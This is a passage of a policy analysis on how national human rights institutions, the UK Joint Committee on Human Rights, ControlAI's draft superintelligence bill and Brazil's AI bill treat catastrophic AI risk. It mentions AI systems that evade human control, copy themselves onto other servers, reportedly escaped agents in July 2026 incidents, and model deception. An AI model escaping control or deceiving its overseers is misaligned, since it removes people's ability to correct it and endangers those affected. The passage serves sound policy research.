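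Few national human rights institutions can stop a company from doing something dangerous. The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that her commission cannot approve or reject a new AI product. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, she also explained that the Human Rights Act covers public bodies but not private ones. The Equality Act does cover employers and service providers, so the EHRC could act against a London developer whose hiring software discriminated, but it has no comparable power over one that lost control of a model.

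Article 77 of the EU's AI Act gives some institutions a new power to obtain documents about AI systems. The power concerns high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, so it does not clearly extend to a frontier model that a company is still training. In March 2026, the networks ENNHRI and Equinet were trying to protect this limited power from a European Commission proposal that rights bodies should get the documents only through market regulators. They feared this would cause delays and let those regulators filter the information.

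### What the documents contain

The table applies the test for named and functional content to nine documents. The five most detailed are two from ENNHRI and Equinet and one each from Australia, Britain and the global network GANHRI. None of these five mentions catastrophe, extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, so the second column shows whether the institution at least discussed general-purpose models. "None reported" means that press coverage or later summaries mention no such content.

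| Document | General-purpose models | Closest functional content | Likely reason for silence on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, guidance on assessing digital activities, 2020 | None reported | Assessors rank harms by severity | Too early |
| Australia, final report on technology, 2021 | None reported | A moratorium on some facial recognition | Too early |
| South Korea, AI guidelines, 2022 | None reported | Human rights impact assessments | Too early |
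| ENNHRI and Equinet, advice on the AI Act, November 2023 | Yes, in detail | Independent assessment of every foundation model | Focus on equality and other rights |
| Australia, submission on guardrails, October 2024 | No | A ban on uses with unacceptable risk | Possibly deliberate |
| South Korea, resolution on the AI Basic Act, September 2025 | None reported | Keeping companies' legal duties in force | Unclear |
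| Britain, EHRC evidence, February 2026 | One passing mention | None | Partly its mandate |
| ENNHRI and Equinet, statement on AI Act changes, March 2026 | No | Direct access to documents | Narrow subject |
| GANHRI, conference statement, April 2026 | No | Mandatory assessments for public bodies | Unclear |

African and Latin American institutions are represented only through GANHRI, whose members come from every region. In GANHRI (2026), the outcome statement of a Geneva conference, the institutions stressed that AI "must remain subject to" meaningful human oversight and independent scrutiny, particularly when public authorities use it. They also wanted mandatory impact assessments to inform decisions about whether to develop a system and whether to keep using it.

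A government that did this could reject a dangerous system before buying it, but the assessments would cover only technology that public authorities use. The network said private developers "should" exercise due diligence and regularly assess high-risk systems. This wording is no stronger than the voluntary UN principles it draws on. The network was most direct about danger to life when it discussed autonomous technology in military and security settings, where it wanted rigorous safeguards but did not describe them.

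### The European proposal on foundation models

The November 2023 document deserves a closer look because it is the only one with detailed recommendations on general-purpose models. At the time, EU lawmakers were in the final negotiations on the AI Act and were considering the strictest rules only for "high-impact" foundation models. Equinet and ENNHRI's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* (2023) objected that the plan involved neither independent assessment nor mitigation of the rights risks of foundation models. The networks recommended four main changes:

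- Independent assessors would examine the risks of all foundation models and generative AI, and there would be measures to reduce those risks.
- The bodies overseeing the models would need expertise in equality and fundamental rights.
- Assessors would have to seek the views of rights institutions, affected people and civil society.
- Rights institutions could complain to the AI Office, the EU body that would supervise these models, in their own name and "without an identifiable victim".

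The last change would have removed one of the main obstacles to using rights law against catastrophe, the need for a victim. The networks wanted the change for a more ordinary reason, that people often don't know an AI system has violated their rights. But an institution could also have used the procedure to complain about a developer's poor containment.

If lawmakers had adopted the whole package, it would nearly have passed the test for functional content. An independent assessor would have examined a particular model, and somebody would have had to reduce the risks the assessor found. But the networks did not ask for a power to halt training, and the expertise they wanted was in equality and fundamental rights. A specialist in discrimination can check whether a model treats women's job applications unfairly, but needs help from other experts to check whether it can copy itself onto another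 company's servers.

The networks warned that foundation models had "proven potential for systemic harm", and made clear in the same sentence that they meant harm to equality and fundamental rights. The phrase could also mislead someone searching for safety terms, because it sounds like the AI Act's concept of systemic risk.

In a joint statement on Equinet's website, the networks asked policymakers to "keep" mandatory third-party assessment. The final Act instead required the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk themselves, and it left most other foundation models out of this duty. The code of practice for those developers then brought loss of control into EU rules. The networks had asked for wider coverage than the EU adopted, but they had not named loss of control. This gives the carrying claim some support, because the networks had designed a procedure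 that could have dealt with that risk. The support is limited, because they designed the procedure for other harms and lawmakers did not adopt all of it.

### Documents written too early

The earliest documents date from 2020, three years before the main public argument about extinction and AI. That year, South Korea's human rights commission gave an opinion on a bill to promote the AI industry and asked the National Assembly to include human rights protections in such laws, The Asia Business Daily reported. The commission's 2022 guidelines covered human dignity, transparency, self-determination, discrimination and impact assessments, according to the same newspaper's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*. In 2024 the commission added a tool for carrying out those assessments.

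The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national institution, also concentrated on assessment. Its 2020 guidance helps companies and others examine the effects of digital products and services. The method comes from the same UN principles on business that Leslie and colleagues used for HUDERIA, so it too puts the most severe harms first. Extinction would therefore come first, but only if the assessor considered it.

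Early publication is a good but incomplete explanation for what national institutions' reports leave out, because the EU's expert group discussed self-improving AI in 2018 and UNESCO's experts wrote about catastrophic harms in May 2020. Both groups included technical experts and philosophers, whereas a national institution mostly employs people who know human rights law.

### Limits of mandate and money

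Stephenson's evidence to the UK committee most clearly shows how a mandate shapes what an institution talks about. The committee's chair, Lord Alton, began by asking the EHRC and two other regulators which AI harms fell outside their powers. Stephenson listed privacy, a fair trial, non-discrimination, and freedom of association and assembly as the rights she thought AI engaged. She did not include the right to life. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said he could not immediately think of a harm that none of the three regulated.

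Later answers suggested a large gap. Breeze said Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", the development of models before anyone uses them. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, accepted there were "open questions around foundation models". When an MP asked how AI agents would affect human rights, Malcolm answered with the data protection issues they raise. Stephenson mentioned general-purpose models once, citing ChatGPT and Grok to make the point that AI is not one thing.

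The EHRC has no legal power to inspect a frontier laboratory, but that doesn't explain why it did not mention the danger. Advising Parliament requires no enforcement power, and the Human Rights Act protects the right to life. Stephenson told the committee that governments have a positive duty to protect human rights and can fulfil it through other laws.

A lack of money is a more convincing explanation, and one that she gave for the EHRC's limited work on AI in general. The commission's annual budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, with a small increase expected for the coming year. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that much of the regulators' enforcement was reactive as a result. ENNHRI found in June 2026 that most of its EU members also faced growing difficulties, including a lack of resources, according to Agence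 Europe's *National human rights institutions concerned about erosion of civic and democratic space*.

But a bigger budget might not lead the EHRC to work on frontier AI. When the committee asked about future needs, Stephenson said the EHRC would use extra money to work with other regulators, look at AI in social security and criminal justice, and promote technology that helps disabled people. These are sensible priorities for an equality regulator, but none involves frontier developers.

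### Whether anyone left the risk out on purpose

The Australian commission's October 2024 submission is the most likely to discuss catastrophic AI risk. It responded to a government paper that proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including general-purpose models. Another response, *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, refers to the government paper's section on loss of control and says the problem is only "gestured at". The commission therefore had an opportunity to comment on loss of control too.

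The commission wrote about hiring software, facial recognition, sexual deepfakes and social scoring, but not loss of control, and gave no reason for the omission. It came closest to giving one when it argued that the government should "urgently address specific examples of harm" without waiting for a full AI law. That argument puts present harms first, but the commission was explaining why some reforms could not wait, not why it had ignored a risk. Its staff may also have felt that they had no expertise to offer on the subject.

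Some of the commission's proposals would still help against catastrophic risk. It asked for an AI Act, an independent AI Commissioner and a category of prohibited uses. It also wanted developers to justify any limitation that a high-risk product places on people's rights, for example by showing that the public interest outweighs the harm. A developer would find it hard to justify a small risk to everyone's life. But the commission proposed prohibiting only certain uses of AI, and it described the commissioner's job mainly as advice, education and support for other regulators, so nobody would have had a clear power to stop a training run.

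GANHRI's silence is harder to classify. Its members were writing in April 2026 about digital technology in general, and their statement covered topics as varied as internet shutdowns and data centres' water use. Volker Türk, who spoke at the same conference about conflict, surveillance, online violence and civic space, had not yet warned of existential risk. The statement summarises what institutions from every region could agree on, which tends to favour subjects that most of them already work on. Timor-Leste's institution, the PDHJ, publicised the statement in *National Human Rights Institutions Unite to Demand Human Rights-Centered Digital Governance* (2026), which emphasised surveillance, discrimination and abuse.

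None of these institutions has publicly said that catastrophic risk falls outside human rights, or that discussing it would distract from present harms. Rights organisations such as Amnesty have been much more open about their priorities. The institutions' silence makes the dilution claim hard to test here, since they have hardly ever written about catastrophe and so had little wording to weaken.

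### What changed after 2023, and after July 2026

The institutions responded to the arrival of ChatGPT mainly by identifying familiar harms in new products. The Australian Human Rights Commission's summary of a submission that apparently dates from 2023 lists chatbots, misinformation, neurotechnology and the metaverse alongside privacy and algorithmic bias. Two years later, Australia's human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, was still chiefly worried about bias. She warned that it could become so entrenched that people would not notice it, according to *Use of AI could worsen racism and sexism in Australia*.

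They also began to pay more attention to companies. The European networks wanted duties on the developers of foundation models, and GANHRI addressed both developers and the organisations that deploy their products. In September 2025 South Korea's commission asked parliament to think carefully before suspending companies' duties under the AI Basic Act, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). That law has separate safety duties for high-performance AI (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). If the proposed suspension covered those duties, the commission was defending protection against dangerous models, perhaps without intending to. Its own research had a different focus, with one of the four surveys it announced in March 2026 covering AI and labour rights.

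There is no sign so far that the AI incidents of July 2026 have changed any institution's guidance, and all nine documents in the table predate them. Anete Ilves, an adviser to Latvia's ombudsman who became chair of ENNHRI's working group on AI in May, described AI's risks to fundamental rights as "a relatively new subject", so the network may still be deciding what to cover.

These institutions could take up frontier AI more easily through the incidents than through a debate about extinction, because they would not have to persuade anyone that humanity might die out. If an escaped agent reads patients' records on a hospital's server, it interferes with their privacy, which every institution already works on. An institution could open an inquiry into that breach, ask why the developer failed to contain its model, and recommend inspections before the next test. It would need technical advisers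 to do this.

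## The UK Parliament's human rights inquiry and its proposed ban on uncontrollable AI

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a ban on developing AI that could escape human control, which none of those institutions had done. The committee had begun its inquiry with privacy, discrimination and remedies. Its recommendation is good evidence that concern about catastrophe can enter a rights-based text during drafting, but weaker evidence that rights language was the reason, because the people who argued for a ban mostly talked about national security.

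### An inquiry into familiar harms

The committee launched the inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. It took written evidence until 5 September and received more than 70 submissions. One of these, *Written evidence RAI0087 submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, covers exactly the three subjects the committee started with. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* describes a submission that recommended treating AI "like any other form of technology". Someone who fears superintelligence would reject that approach because a superintelligence, unlike other technologies, might resist being switched off.

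The committee's chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, was among the first to mention catastrophe in the hearings. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025), he recalled quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats at a session in late October.

A witness that month had nearly the opposite worry, that the scope of the government's planned AI bill would be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The government had promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, and had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A bill with that scope might have covered loss of control and little else. Two years after the promise, the government had not introduced a bill.

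### The right to life and superintelligence

The Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed extinction most directly on 17 December 2025, with two American academics (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, researches AI safety. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton School, studies how AI affects work and education.

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had brought Eliezer Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had been sent unsolicited. He reminded the witnesses that the right to life is the most fundamental human right and asked how concerned they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to 10. Yampolskiy answered 11. Mollick, who was more sceptical that anyone would develop superintelligence, answered four or five but urged the committee not to let his five put them off "listening to the 11s".

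Swayne's question treated superintelligence as a threat to a right that the committee already existed to protect, which is the connection the carrying claim depends on. It also suggests that getting the subject raised can take very little advocacy. Here somebody posted a book to an MP, whereas organisations working on existential risk were almost absent from the Council of Europe's talks.

The discussion soon moved away from rights. Nobody asked whether the state had a duty to protect people from superintelligence. Swayne next asked whether to build a bunker, and Yampolskiy replied that bunkers would not help and that the only chance was not to build superintelligence.

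At the end of the session, Lord Dholakia asked each witness for two recommendations to the government. Yampolskiy wanted the committee to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat, because it could kill people, and therefore to ban its development in the UK. Under his proposal, research could restart if someone found a way to control such a system indefinitely.

He had already suggested that regulators might tell dangerous projects from useful ones by their training data. A developer needs nearly all the available data to train a general superintelligence, but only DNA data, for instance, to train a narrow tool for biology. He acknowledged that a ban based on this distinction would at best delay the problem.

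Mollick preferred a fast-moving public body that would follow the latest models and respond to harms as they appeared. He thought trying to anticipate every harm could make some worse. Responding to harms as they appear is sensible for cheating in schools or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, but it would not help with a system that nobody could switch off. Mollick treated existential risk as a separate topic.

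### What later witnesses added

On 14 January 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Serban warned that today's systems, if left unchecked, could have "catastrophic consequences, including the loss of human life" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel asked how Parliament should legislate for guardrails.

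Serban listed four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deception, leaks of private data, and harmful emotional bonds with chatbots. Members then asked mostly about bias, privacy, labelling and liability. Some of the measures Serban proposed would still be useful against loss of control. He wanted independent auditors to see a company's training data and internal processes as well as its finished model, and protection for engineers who report problems. But he justified the audits mainly as a way to find bias, hallucinations and private data.

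Members also raised existential risk with Meta, Microsoft and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at the final session on 25 February, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Narayan, who had just returned from the summit in New Delhi, welcomed a shift in international talks since Bletchley Park, away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards harms that people experience now.

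The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) for 25 February records Baroness Chakrabarti pressing Narayan on Britain's lack of a prior approval system for AI like the one it has for medicines. He replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, works with developers beforehand. Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily, and it has no statutory powers.

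This was a strong argument for regulating developers, whatever one believes about the risk of extinction. A regulator that can inspect a model only after release can do little to stop it from discriminating and nothing to stop it from escaping during training.

### The recommendation

The committee agreed its report on 9 September 2026 and published it five days later. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 233 paragraphs and 59 numbered findings, 20 of them formal recommendations. The committee wanted an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and an independent regulator that could take systems off the market. It also wanted to prohibit subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data.

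Citing "the very serious human rights risks", the committee's proposal on prohibitions would also ban the development and provision of very powerful AI systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm. The committee gives artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as examples and specifically includes "the capacity to evade effective human control".

This is named content. The quoted wording does not mention extinction, but extinction would plainly count as widespread and very serious harm.

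The committee's proposed ban covers the development of uncontrollable AI, so it would apply while a company was still training a model. By contrast, UNESCO's recommendation prohibits only the use of certain systems, and the Council of Europe's convention mostly excludes research.

The committee's wording leaves it unclear whether the ban would cover all artificial general intelligence (AGI) or only versions that risk serious harm. If it covered all AGI, the several companies openly trying to build it would have to stop that work in Britain. If it covered only the risky versions, each company could continue by arguing that its own system was safe, and the regulator would need some way to check. The committee's sentence sets no threshold, such as a score on a test of whether a model can break out of a sealed environment.

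The ban also does not fit the rest of the scheme. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone provided or deployed them, which is too late to enforce a ban on development. The regulator would need to know about large training runs in advance and be able to halt them.

The committee left the precise list of banned practices to a public consultation. The EU's expert group and UNESCO's experts both weakened their text on long-term risk after consulting the public, so the ban could easily become narrower before it reached a bill.

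### What the summary and press notice left out

Few people will read all 233 paragraphs of the committee's report, and the summary published by UK Parliament does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. In the summary, the committee calls for a ban on "the most dangerous uses of AI" but concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action.

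The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), is more specific about prohibitions. It lists subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data as potential areas for a ban, but does not include very powerful AI.

The notice also leaves out emotion inference, so its writer may have been keeping the list short. But a ban that could close a research laboratory is a much bigger step than a ban on inferring customers' emotions from their faces, and a minister who read only the summary would not know that the committee had proposed it. Even Rijo, who quotes the sentence on superintelligence in full, used emotion inference as the example in his own short summary.

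The committee placed the ban in a long report about present harms, and the ban then received little attention. This is the best evidence in the British case for the dilution claim. The rights framing did not soften the ban, which is blunter than anything in the UNESCO or Council of Europe texts, but it may have made the ban seem less central to the committee's work, since most of the inquiry's evidence was about other things.

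### The link to the Council of Europe convention

The committee wants the AI bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention, which the UK has not yet ratified. Some members visited Strasbourg during the inquiry to discuss it. In February, Narayan told members that he saw no significant obstacle to putting the convention into effect, but that the work was extensive. He said it was "still an open question" whether Britain would extend the convention's obligations to private companies generally.

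The convention does not require the ban on uncontrollable AI that the committee proposed. A British law could still implement the convention and include the ban, because the convention allows states to give people more protection than it requires. The government could also present the ban as the outcome of the assessment that the convention requires.

But a reluctant government could ratify the convention without banning anything, and truthfully claim to have accepted one of the committee's main requests. So although the convention gives the committee a good argument for an AI bill, it does little to support including a ban on uncontrollable AI in that bill.

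### The same goal, argued from national security

Sobel, by then the committee's chair, introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September, the day before the committee agreed its report. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He had made the same case in July in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, where he cited OpenAI's escaped agents and called superintelligence a national security threat, but did not mention human rights.

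The MP who presented a human rights report to the Commons had used a different argument, national security, to support much the same ban. He may have thought it would persuade more of his colleagues.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the group's draft, is far more detailed than the committee's recommendation:

| | Committee's recommendation | ControlAI's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
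| Reason for the ban | Very serious human rights risks | Serious damage to UK security |
| Systems covered | Very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control | AI able to defeat or bypass the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| Activities covered | Development and provision | Development, deployment and operation |
| Who fills in the details | The government, after a public consultation | The Home Secretary, through regulations |
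| Enforcement | An independent regulator with strong sanctions | Inspections, suspension notices and emergency directions |
| Maximum penalty | Not specified | Life imprisonment, or for companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Other AI harms | Discrimination, privacy, remedies and more | Mostly outside its scope |

The draft's main advantage is that it would apply before anyone builds a superintelligence, because it also restricts what it calls precursors. These include large amounts of computing power, certain dangerous skills, and the use of AI to automate AI research. The Home Secretary would have to list four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. In each case, the test is whether the system can do it without meaningful human direction.

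If a London laboratory built a model much better than its last one at breaking into computer networks, ControlAI's draft law would presume that the laboratory's work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Inspectors could enter the building and test the model. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the model's skills were approaching a level that endangered national security, an emergency direction could stop the work for up to six months, even if the laboratory had broken no law. Under the committee's proposal, an official would first have to decide whether the model counted as a "very powerful" system, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

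The draft's breadth may also be its biggest weakness. Deliberately improving a model's ability to hack autonomously would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and intending to produce benefits would be no defence. That could criminalise research meant to protect hospitals or banks. The committee's vaguer wording would make it easier to allow such work.

### How much the framing changed

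ControlAI's draft security text keeps some of the balancing that human rights law requires, which a supporter of the dilution claim might not expect. Before issuing or renewing an emergency direction, the Home Secretary must consider whether it is proportionate to the risk and whether less restrictive measures would be enough, both familiar questions in human rights law. British courts would also have to interpret the Act compatibly with human rights as far as possible, whatever Parliament's reasons for passing it. A developer could therefore challenge either ban on much the same grounds.

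The draft refers explicitly to human rights only once, to protect free expression. In its definition of manipulation, the actions an AI system might persuade people to take exclude speech protected by the European Convention on Human Rights.

The draft has no defence exemption, despite its security language. Its criminal offences bind the Crown, so the government could not build a superintelligence for its own use. By contrast, the Council of Europe's rights-based treaty excludes national defence.

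The framing affects whom the ban protects. ControlAI's definition depends on damage to the security of the United Kingdom, so an AI system that could harm only people abroad might fall outside it. The phrase "widespread and very serious harm" has no such limit. The difference would hardly matter for human extinction, but it could matter if a model developed by British staff disabled another country's power grid.

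### Whether rights language brought the ban in

The committee stated no interest in catastrophic risk when its inquiry began, but by the end it had named superintelligence and loss of control. This late addition supports the carrying claim. The committee's remit also made a rights argument necessary, since it would have been odd for a human rights committee to recommend a ban on security grounds alone. Swayne's question about the right to life showed how to connect catastrophic risk to human rights.

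But the idea of a ban probably came from elsewhere. Yampolskiy asked for one on national security grounds nine months before the report, and Sobel was preparing his own bill while the committee was finishing its text. Recent events may also have influenced the committee. Its introduction acknowledges "many high-profile developments" since it finished taking evidence, a period that includes the July incidents.

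Rights language therefore seems to have allowed the committee to adopt a demand that others had made for different reasons. This role is more modest than is sometimes claimed, but still useful. The ban now has the support of a cross-party committee that campaigners for superintelligence legislation could not have counted on, and it appears alongside proposals that rights groups already wanted.

Successive drafts of the report would show more, particularly if the ban first appeared after July. The committee's formal minutes could also help, because select committees normally record amendments that members put to a vote. The minutes would not show changes that members agreed informally.

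### The government's reaction

The government quickly rejected Sobel's bill as "not the right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were nevertheless exploring narrower measures against national security risks. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind and to seek a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

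The government had until mid-November to respond to the committee. By late November, the deadline had passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International. It and other organisations wrote to Burnham and Narayan to complain about the continued failure to deliver AI regulation based on human rights.

The security argument has had slightly more success so far, with the signatures of dozens of parliamentarians and a hint of government action. This is weak evidence that it works better, because ControlAI had spent months briefing lawmakers on it, while the committee had barely publicised its own argument. Ministers could still promise an AI bill that doesn't address superintelligence, and anyone who compared that promise with the committee's summary would not notice that the ban was missing.

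## Rights-centred AI bills outside the European Union

Legislators who draft national AI bills often start from the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act protects fundamental rights mainly through duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and some organisations must assess a system's effects on rights before they deploy it. Separate rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents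 and keep the model secure. A recital in the preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves, but the Act's articles do not name loss of control.

Brazil, Chile, Canada and South Korea have drafted AI laws since 2022, and none of the four texts mentions catastrophe or loss of control. Brazil's bill is the most useful for judging the effect of rights language, because it is the most firmly based on rights and several versions are public. Its first version contained two clauses that could have helped guard against irreversible harm, but the Senate dropped both.

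### How Brazil's bill developed

According to the Comissão de Juristas' *Relatório Final*, the president of Brazil's Senate appointed a commission of legal experts in 2022 to draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills. The commission finished in December 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed its draft, largely unchanged, as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. A commentary published by RedeGN described the draft as strongly inspired by the EU's proposed AI Act.

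A temporary Senate committee then revised the bill. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, produced several versions in response to nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 without a recorded vote, although three senators objected, according to Congresso em Foco.

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September, which the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has reviewed. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Motta also wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia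 votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

The committee had still not issued its report on 3 August, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur later that month, during an election campaign (PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026)). The Senate's version was therefore still the text before the Chamber. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) reported that the government has added a companion bill to set up the national system of AI regulators.

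### The clauses on irreversible harm

The table compares the bill as Pacheco filed it with the last version that Gomes gave the Senate committee, in December 2024. The committee accepted an amendment on online content when it voted, so the text it approved differs slightly from Gomes's version.

| Subject | Bill as filed, May 2023 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are irreversible or endanger life | A human makes the final decision | Overseers of high-risk systems give priority to irreversible risks |
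| Weak or speculative evidence | Impact assessments must consider it if harm could be irreversible | No such rule |
| First assessment of a system's risk | Compulsory | Good practice, but compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems |
| General-purpose systems | Developers include possible uses in the first assessment | A separate section, with extra duties where there is systemic risk |
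| Research before release | No exclusion | Excluded, except for testing in real conditions |
| Autonomous weapons | Not mentioned | Banned, but systems solely for national defence are outside the law |

Article 11 of the Brazilian bill, as filed, closely followed UNESCO's recommendation. Both called for humans to make the final decision where an AI system's decisions could have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse. UNESCO's clause was advice to governments, but Article 11 would have been law, with fines for companies that ignored it. Like UNESCO's clause, it would have helped mostly before people lost control of AI systems.

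The other clause, in Article 24, was more unusual, because few rights-based texts have dealt so directly with unlikely but permanent harm. It cited the precautionary principle and required impact assessments to consider "incipient, incomplete or speculative" evidence when a system could cause irreversible effects. Developers could not have ignored extinction merely because the evidence for it was speculative, the usual reason for leaving it out. However, the duty applied only to high-risk systems, and the jurists probably had other harms in mind.

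Both clauses were gone by December 2024. The new Article 8 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to prioritise irreversible risks and impacts. But it waives human oversight if oversight is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the company takes effective alternative measures. A developer could argue that its system qualifies for this exception because humans are unable to oversee it. The exception may be reasonable for software that makes thousands of decisions a second, but it is poorly suited to a system that might escape control.

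Gomes's supplementary opinion (*Complementação de Voto*) of 28 November 2024 offers the best clue to the reason. Gomes wanted the bill to be "even more pro-innovation". He wrote that the new version moved away from the European precautionary approach, which critics considered disproportionate and static. He also made the first risk assessment voluntary for most systems and limited the right to human determination to high-risk ones.

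Gomes does not mention either lost clause in that opinion, so any link between the opinion and their loss is inferred. But his reasons were economic, and the same revision also weakened familiar rights protections, so it would be hard to blame rights language for the loss of the two clauses. For example, the bill as filed, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), defined discrimination by listing grounds such as race, gender and political opinion, while the Senate text refers only to personal characteristics.

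### The rights chapter

The Senate text gives anyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it. These rights are useful to someone like a rejected loan applicant but would not help the victims of an engineered pandemic.

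Article 11 of the Senate text of Brazil's AI bill allows people to defend the law's rights and interests in court, individually or collectively, under the country's existing rules on "diffuse" interests. These are interests, such as clean air, shared by people who cannot be listed in advance. Brazilian prosecutors and associations already bring environmental cases on this basis. An association worried about a dangerous model might therefore avoid the victim requirement that makes such complaints difficult at the European Court of Human Rights. It would still need to show that the developer had broken a duty, and most of the bill's duties begin only at release.

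### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The filed bill barely dealt with general-purpose AI. Its drafters had finished within days of ChatGPT's launch. The Senate text has a section on general-purpose AI, and Gomes added the term "systemic risk" on 28 November 2024, less than two weeks before the final vote.

Gomes introduced the term "systemic risk" to limit additional duties to general-purpose systems that posed such risk, so its appearance in the text does not show that the bill had become stronger. Some senators proposed four amendments that would instead have applied the duties only to systems the bill classed as high-risk. Gomes rejected them in his early December opinion, another *Complementação de Voto*. He credited Senator Alessandro Vieira with extending the section to generative AI and, in part, with the duty to provide clear technical documentation.

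Before releasing a general-purpose or generative system, its developer would have to assess the level of risk, including possible systemic risk. If the developer found systemic risk, it would also have to do the following before commercial release:

- describe the model
- document its tests for reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as is appropriate and technically feasible
- document any risks that it could not reduce
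- use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data
- design the system to save energy
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand

Nothing in this list sets a level of risk at which the developer must stop, so a developer could record that its model might escape control and then release it anyway. The regulator can also simplify or waive the duties, depending on the risk and the state of the technology.

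Brazil's bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects from a general-purpose and generative system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Unlike the EU definition, it does not mention public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It also does not tie systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, as the EU does, and it sets no computing threshold. A developer could reasonably conclude that a chatbot used by millions carries systemic risk because of bias, and devote the whole assessment to bias.

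This is fairly good evidence that rights language narrowed a concept borrowed from a safety regime. The change may matter less in court than the wording suggests, because Brazil's constitution protects the right to life, and a judge could hardly find that a catastrophe had no significant impact on that right. But the people who carry out assessments are likely to start from the definition, and this one directs them towards the harms that rights specialists already know.

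### Where the duties came from

Most of these duties were probably copied from Europe, though from a version of the AI Act that never became law. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that included an article on foundation models. Brazil's Article 30 follows it closely:

| Subject | European Parliament, June 2023 | Brazil's Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks left after development | Document those that the developer cannot mitigate | The same |
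| Energy | Use applicable standards to reduce energy, resources and waste | The same, taking account of the context of use |
| Instructions | Extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions | Technical documentation and intelligible instructions |
| Ways of supplying the model | Duties apply to standalone, embedded and open-source models and to services | The same |
| Harms to reduce | Health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Rights, the environment, information integrity, expression and access to information |
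| Outside experts | Named as one way to find and reduce risks | Not mentioned |

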